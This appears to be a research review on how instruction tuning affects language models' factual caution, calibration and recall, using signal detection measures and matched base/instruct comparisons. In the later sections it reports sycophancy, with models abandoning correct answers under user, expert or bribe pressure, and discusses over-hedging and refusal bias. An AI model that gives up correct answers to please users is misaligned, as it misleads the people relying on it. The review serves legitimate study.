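# How instruction tuning changes the factual caution and calibration of language models

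## What instruction tuning is and how its effects are tested

Instruction tuning turns a language model from a predictor of text into an assistant that answers questions and carries out requests. A developer first creates a base model by training a neural network to predict what comes next in a very large body of text, much of it web pages. The developer then trains the base model further on examples of good answers, on judgments about which of two answers is better, and often on problems whose solutions a program can check. Developers call this second phase post-training and the resulting model an instruct model. The chatbots that the public uses are instruct models. Strictly, "instruction tuning" means only the training on example answers, but many researchers use the term for all of post-training.

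### How a base model produces text

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. For example, given the unfinished sentence "Work on the Eiffel Tower began in the year", a base model that treats each year as a single token might assign a probability of 0.6 to 1887 (the correct year), 0.3 to 1889 (the year the tower opened) and 0.1 to 1888. To generate text, a program picks one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text.

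A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The network's raw scores z become probabilities through the formula

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where T is the temperature. At T = 1 the three years keep the probabilities above. At T = 0.5 they become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and at T = 2 about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. As T approaches zero the program always picks the likeliest token, a practice known as greedy decoding. A model that writes "1887" a hundred times out of a hundred at zero temperature may therefore have given that year a probability of only 0.6.

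The probabilities come from training with cross-entropy loss. For each token in the training text, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually followed. A probability of 0.6 gives a loss of about 0.5, a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6, and training adjusts the network to lower the average. If 1887 follows the phrase in a share q of cases and the model gives it probability p, the average loss is −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p), which is smallest when p = q, so the best predictor matches the frequencies in its text. If three documents in ten wrongly give 1889, it gives 1889 a probability of 0.3. In *Position*, Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025) describe a mismatch between training, which optimizes a base model for plausible text, and evaluation, in which researchers score it for correct answers. They argue that better source texts do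 not remove the mismatch, because good textbooks also print wrong answers in order to explain them.

### From predictor to assistant

Given the question "In what year did work on the Eiffel Tower begin?", a base model may continue with 1887 or with four more questions about Paris. Both are good predictions of text, since many web pages with one quiz question contain others. GPT-3, OpenAI's base model of 2020, behaved this way. When asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it produced a list of similar requests about gravity, relativity and the big bang, in the example that OpenAI published. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) traces GPT-3's faults partly to next-word training. Chan and colleagues describe subtler continuations that are also good predictions of text, such as a wrong answer followed by an explanation of why it is wrong, or an answer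 that becomes the first half of a true-or-false item.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is usually the first remedy. The developer collects instructions with model answers, for instance the Eiffel question with "Work on the Eiffel Tower began in 1887", and continues training with the same next-token loss, now counted only on the answer's tokens. The network therefore learns to write answers to questions, not the questions themselves. SFT uses much less data than pretraining. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining for the open model family of the same name, and about 2.2 million prompts for the SFT of the instruct model.

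SFT also introduces the chat template, a set of markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's. In the training data, a satisfactory answer always follows the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so the marker becomes a strong cue to answer. Base models have not learned this cue. When Ettinger and colleagues added the special markers to the last part of base training, the model scattered them through its output. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 49 to 0, mainly because the scoring program could no longer find the answers. A template written in ordinary words did little harm, and the team introduced the special markers only during SFT.

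After SFT, many developers train on preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), as Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied it to GPT-3, people rank several answers to the same prompt. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict the rankings. The developer then adjusts the language model to maximize

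average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

where the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ, and β sets its weight. The second term keeps the language model near the kind of text on which the reward model is reliable. For the Eiffel question, the ranked answers might be a bare "1887", a paragraph on the foundations, and "I am not certain". Whichever style the raters favour earns more reward, and a rater who does not look up the date can judge only how the answer reads.

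Direct preference optimization (DPO) doesn't use a separate reward model. *InstructionCP* (2024) describes its loss as derived from the Bradley–Terry model, which converts the difference between two scores into the probability that one option beats the other. An answer's score is how much its log-probability has risen since the start of this stage. Training widens the gap between the scores of the preferred answer ("1887") and the rejected one ("1889"). The preferences don't have to come from people. In many of the pairs for Olmo 3 Instruct, the answer labelled as preferred came from a large model and the other from a much smaller one.

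The most recent addition is reinforcement learning with checkable answers. A program compares the model's final answer with a stored one and, in the simplest case, gives 1 for a match and 0 for anything else, so "I do not know" scores the same as a wrong answer. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers can drop the penalty for straying from the starting model because the scoring rule is fixed. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek made its model R1-Zero without any other tuning stage, by applying such rewards, for accuracy and format, directly to a base model.

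### What tuning might change

When asked for a year in the Eiffel Tower's history, a base model and its instruct version may give different years, or only one of them may give a year at all. The instruct model might abstain by writing "I do not know". Abstaining is distinct from declining a question on ethical grounds and from failing to answer it, as the base model does if it lists more quiz questions. The two models can also differ in confidence, which can be seen in their wording or measured from token probabilities. One reply might contain "probably" or "90% certain", and the probability of the token "1887" might rise from 0.6 in the base model to 0.95 in the instruct model without any change in the wording.

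One of these changes can occur without the other. A model may learn to decline obscure questions and still put more probability on every answer it gives. A more conservative model is one that requires more evidence before it asserts something, and a higher share of right answers does not establish that.

### Matched pairs and what confounds them

The direct test of instruction tuning is to compare a base model with the instruct model made from it on the same questions. The two share an architecture and a pretraining run, so they differ only in what the developer did after that run. But one pair is weak evidence for a general claim. *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans, 2026) tested 23 matched pairs from six families and measured how often social pressure made a model give up a correct answer. The instruct model kept its correct answers more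 often than the base model in 17 pairs and less often in six, and five of those six had 4 billion parameters or fewer. A study of a single small pair could therefore have found the opposite of the overall pattern.

A developer can do a great deal to a model between the base and instruct versions. De Marez and colleagues use "instruct" for the model at the end of each vendor's whole pipeline, and of their six model families, only OLMo 2 had checkpoints from the SFT and DPO stages at matching sizes. Ettinger and colleagues began the SFT of Olmo 3 Instruct from a version they had already trained on long reasoning traces, because this raised its scores. Differences between the Olmo 3 base and instruct models may therefore be partly due to that reasoning data.

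Some base models have also been trained on assistant text. The same team mixed instruction data into the last part of base training. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that DeepSeek used only web pages and e-books for its V3 base model, but found that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. Liu and colleagues measured the effects by giving base models 500 mathematics questions with no template and having another model judge whether each response tried to answer the question or merely continued the text. The Qwen2.5 base models tried to answer every time. DeepSeek's V3 base model did so least often of those tested, and Liu and colleagues called it nearly pure. When a base model already behaves like an assistant, comparing it with its instruction-tuned version will tend to understate what tuning does.

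When developers publish every intermediate version of a model, researchers can attribute a change to a particular training stage. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists such versions for OLMo 2, OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and Zephyr, and *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes another model with published versions from pretraining through SFT and DPO to reinforcement learning. Identifying the parent of a given version can still take work. *Coopshift* (2026), which follows seven lineages through base, SFT and preference-trained versions, notes that InternLM2 has two published base models, only one of which is the parent of the SFT version.

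Prompts also complicate comparisons between base and instruct models, because a format that suits one may handicap the other. *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs* (2026) gave instruct models a direct question inside their chat template and base models a statement to complete. Each format suits its model, but using different formats mixes the effect of training with the effect of the prompt. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) gave both kinds of model the same text, then retested 21 instruct models with templates because the shared format might be unfair to them. How much the choice matters depends on the measurement. For Qwen2.5 models, *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) reports that the template greatly enlarged the measured preference margin in some instruct models but did not change the direction of the base–instruct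 difference at any size.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) uses a cleaner design with a third condition. It tests six pairs of models, running the base model with a plain prompt, the instruct model with the same prompt, and the instruct model with its chat template. Comparing the first two conditions isolates the effect of the changed weights, and comparing the last two shows the effect of the template and the wording that goes with it. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, Llama 3.1 8B scored 62.8%, 68.8% and 69.1% in the three conditions, so nearly all of its gain came from the weights.

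Base models usually need help to answer at all, most often a few solved examples in the prompt. Chan and colleagues warn that a model may copy the examples' format or the mix of answers they contain. This is a serious problem for work on factual caution, because if every example question is followed by an answer, the model learns from the prompt never to abstain. Leaving the examples out also causes problems. When *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) gave identical prompts to the base and instruct versions of Olmo 3 7B, the base model wrote 433 tokens on average and the instruct model 31, and a keyword rule for spotting refusals was useless on the base model's output.

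Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026) show in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* how much the prompt and the grading program can change a comparison between base and instruct models. They counted a mathematics problem as solved if any of 20 attempts was right. With eight worked examples in the prompt, the Llama 3 70B base model solved 95.4% of GSM8K and its instruct version 91.5%. Without examples, the instruct version fell about 33 points behind the base model, so the tuned model depended more on the examples in this test. On a set of harder problems, the Qwen3 14B base model scored 10.8 points higher than its instruct version under one grading program and 0.8 points higher under another. For Kimi-K2, which version scored higher depended on the grading program. The study also used different sampling methods for the base and instruct models, so the gaps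 cannot measure the effect of tuning alone.

All of this work depends on access to base models, which the developers of the leading commercial assistants rarely publish. For this reason, Munjal and colleagues studied only open-weight models, whose trained networks anyone can download. Even some open-weight models, such as Qwen 3 32B, have no released base version to compare with the tuned one. Most direct evidence on how tuning affects factual accuracy and confidence therefore comes from open-weight models, many of them small, and we can only infer that it applies to the strongest commercial systems.

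### Opposed expectations

Researchers have had reasons to expect quite different results from instruction tuning. One expectation is that it makes models more careful. Ouyang and colleagues found that their tuned models made up information in 21% of cases, against 41% for GPT-3, and they listed long, hedging answers to simple questions among the remaining faults. The percentages come from tasks such as summarizing, where the output should contain only information from the prompt, so they do not measure how well a model handles facts from memory.

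Others expect tuning to make models less cautious. Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, ran SFT on base models and concluded that training all the weights increased fabrication because the models imitated the long, detailed answers in the tuning data even when they lacked the knowledge, and filled the gaps with phrases from similar training examples. Training only a small set of added weights mostly changed how responses begin. However, their datasets were small and public, and Meta's chat version of Llama 2 7B outperformed every model they tuned.

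A third view, the superficial alignment hypothesis, is that a model gains its knowledge in pretraining and that post-training mostly teaches it format and style. Some evidence from models' internal components fits this view. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compares a base model with an instruct model and reports that post-training barely changed the components that retrieve answers but more than doubled the effect of the strongest components that carry a user's stated opinion.

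But a change in expression can be large. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) trained simple classifiers (probes) on the internal states of six base models and their tuned versions, then compared the probes' results with the models' answers. The probes did well at identifying whether a person or an AI wrote a German text, but the models answered badly, and tuning made their answers worse on average. The probes were nearly perfect throughout at identifying whether a negated statement was true. Several base models still answered that question poorly, and tuning fixed their answers.

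## What it means for a model's factual output to be conservative

A tuned model that gives fewer wrong answers than its base model may have learned more facts, become better at recognizing its own mistakes, or started to answer less often. It is more conservative only if its threshold for answering has risen. Signal detection theory offers a way to measure that threshold separately.

### Evidence and the threshold for answering

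Signal detection theory applies wherever someone has to tell two kinds of case apart on imperfect evidence, as Stanislaw and Todorov explain in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (1999). In one of their examples, a jury sees evidence that is stronger on average against guilty defendants than against innocent ones. The strength of the evidence overlaps between the two groups, so jurors need a cut-off above which they convict. With a high, or conservative, cut-off, they convict few innocent people but acquit more guilty ones. A low, or liberal, cut-off has the opposite effect. Instructions about the meaning of reasonable doubt change how willing jurors are to convict, but not how well they tell the guilty from the innocent.

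For factual questions, the two kinds of case are questions on which the model's best answer is right and questions on which it is wrong. The best answer is the one the model gives when it has to answer. The evidence is whatever quantity inside the model governs whether it answers, perhaps the probability of the answer's tokens. A hit is answering when the best answer is right, and a false alarm is answering when it is wrong. The hit rate H is the share of right best answers that the model actually gives, and the false-alarm rate FA is the share of wrong ones that it gives. Two measures follow:

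d' = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

Here z is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. It turns a proportion into a distance in standard deviations, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Discrimination, d', is the distance between the average evidence for right answers and the average evidence for wrong ones. When d' is 0, the model gives right and wrong answers equally readily. The criterion, c, is the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between the two averages. A positive c is conservative and a negative c is liberal.

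To calculate H, a researcher must know how the model would have answered the questions it declined. Memory researchers faced the same problem with people. Goldsmith and Koriat (2008), in *The Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy and Informativeness*, describe an experiment in which people answered every question on a general-knowledge test and rated their confidence, then retook the test with the option of leaving blanks. They earned a bonus for each right answer, and the penalty for a wrong answer was equal to the bonus in one group and ten times as large in the other. The group with the heavier penalty answered 45% of the questions, compared with 52% in the other group, and the confidence threshold that best accounted for their choices was 0.84, compared with 0.61.

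The penalties also determine the best threshold. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses k points, an answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − k(1 − p). This is positive, and answering is worthwhile, when p is above k/(1 + k). The best thresholds in the experiment were therefore 0.50 and about 0.91. A more conservative model is better only where errors are penalized heavily enough.

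A prompt can also change how readily a model gives an answer. Laubrock told models what share of a set of texts an AI had written. Base models adjusted their judgments less than this information warranted, and most tuned models adjusted theirs more. A measured criterion therefore describes a model under a particular prompt.

### Three models compared

Suppose we ask a base model and two tuned versions of it the same 100 questions, and each model's best answer is right on 50 of them.

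| Model | Right answers given | Wrong answers given | H | FA | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 40 | 20 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.10 | −0.29 |
| Tuned model A | 30 | 10 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 1.10 | +0.29 |
| Tuned model B | 45 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 2.12 | −0.22 |

For the base model, z(0.80) is 0.842 and z(0.40) is −0.253, so d' = 0.842 + 0.253 = 1.095 and c = −½ (0.842 − 0.253) = −0.294.

Both tuned models give 10 wrong answers, compared with the base model's 20, but only model A became more conservative. It discriminates no better than the base model and also gives ten fewer right answers. Model B discriminates much better and gives five more right answers than the base model. Its criterion differs from the base model's by only 0.07, well within the sampling error for a test of 100 questions.

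Accuracy on answered questions and the number of questions answered would both be misleading measures of caution here. Accuracy is 67% for the base model, 75% for A and 82% for B, which would make B seem the most careful of the three. B also answers fewer questions than the base model (55 against 60), although their thresholds are almost the same.

At the threshold, the evidence is exp(c × d') times as likely to come from a right answer as from a wrong one. Since half of the best answers are right, this ratio is also the odds that an answer exactly at the threshold is right. The corresponding probabilities are 42% for the base model, 58% for A and 39% for B. Model A therefore withholds some answers that are somewhat more likely to be right than wrong, while the other two models do not.

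Two models can have similar scores but opposite thresholds. *Sensitivity or Criterion* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) discusses two models on When2Call, a test of whether a model uses a software tool only when it needs one. Gemma 2 9B scored 0.65 and Phi-3.5-mini scored 0.64. Gemma rarely used the tool, even where it should have, while Phi used it on most examples, including many where it should not have. When2Call does not test factual recall, but a single accuracy score would hide the same kind of difference in a test that does.

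### Four forms of conservative output

A model asked what year work on the Eiffel Tower began can abstain ("I don't know"), hedge ("probably 1887") or be less specific ("in the 1880s"). If it is writing a paragraph about the tower, it can also make fewer claims by leaving the date out. Goldsmith and Koriat describe similar options for a witness in court who has sworn to tell the whole truth and nothing but the truth. The witness can avoid false testimony by withholding doubtful details or stating them more generally, but both give the court less information.

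The formulas apply directly to abstention. They also apply to hedging if a model has two thresholds, one for answering at all and a higher one for answering without a hedge. A researcher can then calculate c for each threshold.

Specificity is harder to fit into this account because it changes which answers are right. In the earlier Eiffel Tower example, the most likely year had a probability of only 0.6, but all the candidate years were in the 1880s. If the model's threshold is 0.8, no single year passes, but "in the 1880s" does. A model with a strict threshold could therefore answer every question if its answers were vague enough. *Eyewitness accuracy and retrieval effort* gives a similar example in people. A witness whose memory of a "green sport jacket" has weakened may report a "jacket", which loses detail without reducing the number of items reported. A threshold for accuracy alone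 would always favour the vaguest answer. In the dual-criterion model of memory, which *Computer Mediated Social Comparative Feedback Does Not Affect Metacognitive Regulation* summarizes, people therefore also try to satisfy a separate criterion for informativeness.

A drop in the number of claims is hard to interpret because nobody has a list of the claims the model left out. Suppose tuning shortens a biography from 20 claims, four of them false, to 10 claims, two of them false. The number of false claims has halved, but their share is still 20%, which suggests that the model wrote less without favouring the claims it had better evidence for.

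### Behaviour that resembles factual caution

Ethical refusal is a different detection task with its own d' and c, so a model can readily refuse dangerous requests and still readily assert doubtful dates. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) treated unsafe requests as the signal and refusal as the response. They tested 13 models under various system prompts, the instructions a developer places before a conversation. The prompts mainly changed the models' willingness to refuse, measured by c, and had smaller, less consistent effects on how well refusals separated unsafe requests from safe ones. Average c was 0.55 under prompts that favoured answering and 0.30 under prompts that favoured refusing.

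The sign of c depends on which behaviour counts as the response. Gupta and Tanwisuth count refusals, so a lower c in their results means more refusing. *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether models that carry out tasks recognize when not to act, counts abstentions, so a positive c means a bias towards acting. Between two generations of DeepSeek models, c rose from 0.49 to 0.76 while d' barely changed, from 1.27 to 1.32. This means the newer generation was more inclined to act, but under the formulas used here for factual answers, the same rise would mean more caution.

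A timid style can also be mistaken for a high threshold for making claims. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026) point out in *Machine Psychometrics* that a model can use phrases of uncertainty such as "I may be wrong" without changing which claims it makes. Apologies and polite disclaimers can mislead in the same way, since they needn't depend on the evidence for any claim.

Off-task output can especially distort comparisons with base models, which may continue a question with more questions. Suppose that the base model in the table does this a quarter of the time, whether or not its best answer is right, and that a grading program scores these replies as abstentions. H falls to 0.60 and FA to 0.30, so the measured criterion rises from −0.29 to +0.14 and d' drops from 1.10 to 0.78. The base model now looks cautious, and tuning that only taught it to stay on task would appear to make it less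 conservative. Graders therefore need a separate category for off-task replies.

### Hard cases

A model that always writes "I don't know" is as conservative as possible, and useless. Its hit rate and false-alarm rate are both zero, and z(0) is minus infinity, so calculating d' and c requires a correction. Stanislaw and Todorov describe a common one, which adds 0.5 to the number of hits and of false alarms and 1 to the number of questions of each kind. With 50 questions of each kind, d' is then 0 and c is +2.33. With 500 of each kind, c would be +3.09, so its value depends on the size of the test as well as on the model. A d' of 0 doesn't show that the model lacks information about which of its answers would be right. *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) gives the example of a person too shy to express high confidence in any judgment, whose ratings hide whatever insight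 the person has. A researcher could look for this information in a model by forcing it to answer and recording the token probabilities.

A model that hedges every sentence equally is a harder case, because its criterion depends on what counts as an assertion. If "probably 1887" counts, the hedges don't change H, FA or c. If only plain statements count, the model asserts nothing, and its criterion is as high as that of the model that always abstains. But a universal "probably" may just be a habit of wording. One test is to ask something trivial, such as whether Paris is in France. If the model still hedges, the hedge carries no information about the strength of the evidence, and calling the output conservative would be misleading.

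A model that answers only easy questions is conservative and also discriminates well. Suppose it would get 50 of 100 questions right if it answered them all, but it abstains on all except 25 of those 50 and one of the 50 it would get wrong. Then d' is 2.05, c is +1.03 and 96% of its answers are right. But a model that never abstains could also score 96% if all the questions were easy. High accuracy is therefore evidence of caution only if the test includes questions the model would get wrong.

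Declining questions helps only if the model declines the ones it would get wrong. In *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, Koriat and Goldsmith (1996) found that people who may withhold answers are more accurate but generally report less. A later chapter by Goldsmith and Koriat shows that this trade-off depends on how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, using simulated people whose best answers are right half the time. If their confidence is unrelated to correctness, raising the confidence threshold for answering leaves accuracy at 50% and only reduces the number of right answers. If confidence separates right from wrong perfectly, any threshold above zero gives 100% accuracy without losing any right answers.

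A model can learn more facts without becoming more conservative, because "conservative" here refers to how much evidence the model requires before it answers. Suppose that the base model's best answers are now right on 75 questions instead of 50, while H stays at 0.80 and FA at 0.40. The model now gives 60 right answers and 10 wrong ones. Its wrong answers have halved, as they did for models A and B, but its discrimination (d') and criterion (c) have not changed. However, an answer exactly at the old threshold now has a 68% chance of being right, up from 42%, because more of the model's best answers are right to begin with. The model would have to lower its threshold to keep giving answers that have a 42% chance of being right.

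### Where the theory fits badly

In a hearing test, the experimenter decides whether to play a tone, and the listener's caution can't change that. But a language model generates the answer it then judges, as Cacioli (2026) notes in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, which applies the theory to factual questions. Tuning may therefore change the answer as well as the judgment. The three-model example avoids this problem by assuming that every model has 50 right and 50 wrong best answers. In practice, a tuned model might correct ten of the base model's mistakes but have only weak evidence for the corrected answers. These would lower the average evidence for right answers, so d' could fall even though the model got more answers right.

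The assumption of two normal distributions with equal spread is also doubtful. Fleming and Lau explain that when people judge their own answers, the evidence for right and wrong answers has different spreads and is far from normal, so a d' calculated from such judgments can change with a person's general level of confidence. This d' also tends to rise as the task gets easier. At the hardest extreme, someone who is guessing cannot tell lucky guesses from unlucky ones. Checking whether the assumption holds takes more than a single pair of H and FA. It requires pairs at several thresholds, for example from graded confidence ratings.

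The zero point of c also varies between tests. Dong and colleagues warn that c depends on each benchmark's mix of examples. Suppose the 50 questions the base model gets wrong were replaced with more obscure ones, on which the evidence for its best answer is one standard deviation weaker. If the threshold stays the same, FA drops from 0.40 to 0.11 and c moves from −0.29 to +0.21. The same model would thus count as liberal on the first set of questions and conservative on the second. Values of c are therefore comparable only for models tested on the same questions.

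The criterion also reflects preferences for particular words. Dong and colleagues asked models whether using a tool was wise, then reversed the question so that "No" meant using it. Most of the 16 models they tested this way stayed conservative, but in four the apparent reluctance to act was largely a preference for the word "No". A tuned model could similarly prefer the phrase "I don't know".

Finally, a change in confidence can look like a change in threshold. If a model answers whenever its confidence exceeds 0.7, and tuning makes it more confident about everything, it will give more answers, both right and wrong, and c will fall although the threshold is still 0.7. Goldsmith (2011), in *Quantity-Accuracy Profiles or Type-2 Signal Detection Measures*, therefore prefers to estimate the threshold from stated confidence and to measure overconfidence separately. This method has the opposite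 weakness, since people may change the numbers they report without feeling any more or less sure.

Goldsmith was replying to Philip Higham, who favours signal detection measures and used them in *No Special K!* (2007) to study how students decide which questions to answer on a college admission test. Students who received feedback on their answers appeared to have a lower cut-off for answering when Higham estimated it from their stated confidence. Higham thought the feedback had changed only how they used the confidence scale. Goldsmith found it as plausible that they had become less confident and lowered their cut-off to match, but accepted that the data fit either account. For a language model, c still describes how readily it asserts its right and wrong answers, but explaining a change in c also requires measuring the model's confidence. Goldsmith also argues that free answering requires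 at least three measures, because d' and c leave out how many of the best answers are right.

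## Factual reliability: whether tuning changes what a model gets right

Tuning could change how many of a model's best answers are right by changing which facts the network stores or how often it retrieves them. Suppose a base model correctly answers that work on the Eiffel Tower began in 1887, but the tuned model answers 1889. The tuned model may have lost the right year, or it may still give it when the question is worded differently. Consistency is separate from accuracy, since a model that gives the same answer to every wording of a question is consistent even if that answer is wrong.

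Even strong models often fail to recall facts they have encoded. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) sorts the errors of 13 models into those on facts the model never encoded and those on facts it encoded but could not recall. The frontier models failed to recall 26–34% of the facts when answering directly, and 11–12% when they could reason first. Recall failures made up more than 70% of the errors of OpenAI's GPT-5.2. A drop in accuracy after tuning is therefore weak evidence that tuning erased facts from the model.

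### A loss when models list facts

*The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall* (Khalil and Mourad, 2026) reports a case in which a tuned model recalled less than its base model. Khalil and Mourad entered a competition in which a model receives a subject and a relation, such as a country and "borders", and must list every correct object. Entrants could use a model of up to 32 billion parameters, but they could not use search or fine-tune the model. Their system scored 0.6836 with the Gemma 3 27B base model, and their best system for the instruct version scored 0.5681.

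The score for each question is 2T / (|S| + |G|), where S is the model's list, G is the correct list and T is the number of matches. If a country has four neighbours and the model lists five, three of them correct, the model scores 6/9, or 0.67. When the correct list is empty, as for the place of death of a living person, an empty answer scores 1 and any other answer scores 0.

The base model's prompt contains a few completed lines, such as one giving the area of Lake Victoria, and ends with an unfinished line about the target lake instead of a question. The program samples 64 to 256 continuations. For areas, it groups numbers that lie within 5% of each other and returns the median of the largest group. For lists, it keeps each answer whose share of the samples reaches a threshold, which Khalil and Mourad fitted on training questions. For example, a city of death has to appear in at least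 40% of 128 samples. If no answer reaches the threshold, the program returns an empty list.

The instruct model was run with a chat prompt and a different selection program, which checked each candidate with a yes-or-no question and estimated its probability. The 0.116 gap between the two scores therefore combines the effects of the weights, the prompt and the selection method.

In an appendix ablation, Khalil and Mourad ran the base and instruct models in four matched pairs with the base model's whole system, so that only the weights differed. For Gemma 3 27B, the tuned weights lowered the score by 0.085, about three-quarters of the original gap. This implies a score of about 0.60 for the instruct model, slightly higher than its score with its own chat system. The table shows these losses alongside results from a smaller test on the areas of 100 places.

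| Pair | Areas right, base | Areas right, tuned, same kind of prompt | Right area in at least one sample, base → tuned (chat) | Loss on the full task from tuned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 88% | 58% | 95% → 69% | 0.085 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 72% | 32% | 84% → 47% | 0.085 |
| Mistral Nemo | 71% | 66% | 90% → 87% | 0.016 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 72% | 64% | 82% → 77% | 0.000 |

The ablation supports the claim that the weights cause the loss, but only for the two Gemma 3 models. Gemma 2 27B, which is from the same developer and nearly the same size as the larger Gemma 3 model, lost nothing on the full task, so tuning does not always cause the loss. Khalil and Mourad also designed the system around a base model. Voting over many samples helps little when the samples are nearly identical, so a tuned model with less varied output may be at a disadvantage.

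They conclude that the tuned Gemma 3 model forgot facts, because the right area often appeared in none of its samples. That conclusion goes further than the evidence, since a network can still store a fact that doesn't appear in its samples. An answer with a probability of 0.1 has a 72% chance of appearing at least once in 12 samples, and one with a probability of 0.01 has an 11% chance. But sharpening the probabilities alone would not have changed the most likely answer, and Gemma 3 27B's most frequent answer was right much less often after tuning, so something in the ranking of answers changed. Abstention can't explain this drop in accuracy either, since every place has an area.

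### Why other tests show a gain

Tuned models usually do better than their base models on multiple-choice tests, as Llama 3.1 8B did on MMLU. In *Does Instruction Tuning Make LLMs More Consistent?*, Fierro, Li and Søgaard (2024) compared the original LLaMA 7B with ten versions of it, each tuned on a different instruction dataset, on both a multiple-choice test and a sentence-completion task. Accuracy on MMLU, the multiple-choice test, rose from 31.1% to between 33.6% and 45.3%. On ParaRel, where the model completes factual statements such as "X was born in", the base model scored 71.8% and the tuned versions scored between 69.6% and 73.6%.

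Some of the MMLU gain probably comes from learning the format. The base model had no solved examples in its prompt and scored only slightly above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Multiple choice is also easier than open recall, because the options can leave out the wrong answer a model would otherwise give. Suppose a model asked when work on the Eiffel Tower began gives 1889 a probability of 0.5 and 1887, the correct year, 0.4. It would get the open question wrong but choose correctly from 1875, 1887, 1901 and 1910, because 1889 isn't listed. A listing task is harder still, since the model must produce every item itself and loses points for false ones. Tuning can therefore improve a model's choice among given answers while reducing the number of facts it produces unaided.

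Fierro and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether tuning makes answers less sensitive to wording. They measured consistency on ParaRel as the share of paraphrases that received the same top answer. Consistency was 81.9% for the base model and ranged from 80.5% to 84.8% for the tuned ones. Six of the ten tuned models exceeded the base model by more than 1.4 points, which was the standard deviation of the base model's result across contexts. On MMLU, the difference between the best and worst of three instructions was 1.6 points for the base model and 0.2 to 1.1 points for the tuned ones.

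To explain the improvement, the researchers took the model's internal state at the last token of the subject's name and converted it into a ranking of words. In all the tuned models, more of the top 50 words were ones that appear near that name in Wikipedia. Tuning therefore seems to help a model gather material about a subject. A later step selects the attribute needed to answer the question, and it worked less well in the tuned models with low consistency. Gathering more relevant material does not necessarily lead to more correct answers, which is consistent with the flat ParaRel accuracy.

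### How firmly models hold their answers

Consistency can also extend to related claims. A model may assign "Oslo is in Norway" as high a probability as "Paris is in France" but also assign a substantial probability to "Oslo is in Sweden", which makes its support for the first claim less stable. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) measure this stability in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*. They train a probe to classify statements as true, false or neither. For each statement P that the probe classifies as true, they apply a second probe to sentences like "Given x, P", where x is any other statement that the first probe does not classify as false. The stability of P is the share of these sentences in which the estimated probability of P stays above a threshold.

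One study compared 12 instruct models of 3 to 72 billion parameters with their base versions on statements about city locations, uses of medicines and word definitions. Among statements that both members of a pair supported, average stability was higher in the instruct model in 28 of 36 comparisons. The size of the difference varied widely. Each model has its own threshold, set at the lowest probability among the statements that its probe classifies as true, so part of a difference may come from the threshold.

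The stability measure is somewhat related to how models behave. Dies and colleagues matched more and less stable statements that an instruct model supported about equally, then challenged the model three times in conversation. Its support for the less stable statements shifted more in 30 of 36 settings, although the confidence interval for the difference was entirely above zero in only 11. The relationship was weaker in base models, perhaps because they are poorly suited to conversation. Higher stability after tuning is not evidence of accuracy, because a false belief can also be stable.

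De Marez and colleagues tested more directly whether models keep right answers under pressure. Each question offered the right answer and a plausible wrong one. For each model, they kept only questions that it had answered correctly at least once in 20 free attempts and on which it preferred the right option. They then added a sentence endorsing the wrong option, for example from a confident user or an expert. The 56 models gave up 55% of their right answers after an expert's argument and 17% after an endorsement from a very unsure user. When the added sentence mentioned a person's status or a reward but endorsed no answer, they gave up less than 1%.

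On the same questions, the base models in the 23 matched pairs gave up 23.3% of their right answers under pressure, and the instruct models gave up 16.3%. The improvement was 9.1 percentage points when a user stated a belief, 6.3 when the pressure came from an authority and only 0.7 for a bribe. The average improvement of 7 points holds up when De Marez and colleagues resample the 87 questions, but not when they treat the model pairs as the sample, because several small models got worse with tuning. Above 7 billion parameters, the instruct models did better in all their paired tests.

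Their analysis also separates two reasons why a model might resist. They define a margin as log P(right option) − log P(wrong option), so that

margin under pressure = margin before pressure + shift caused by pressure

and the model gives in when the result is negative. A model with a margin of 2 gives in to a shift of −3. If tuning raises the margin to 8, the model withstands even a shift of −5. Something like this happened in the matched pairs. Tuning raised the median margin by 10.75, and pressure shifted the tuned models further towards the wrong answer than the base models, by a median of 2.67.

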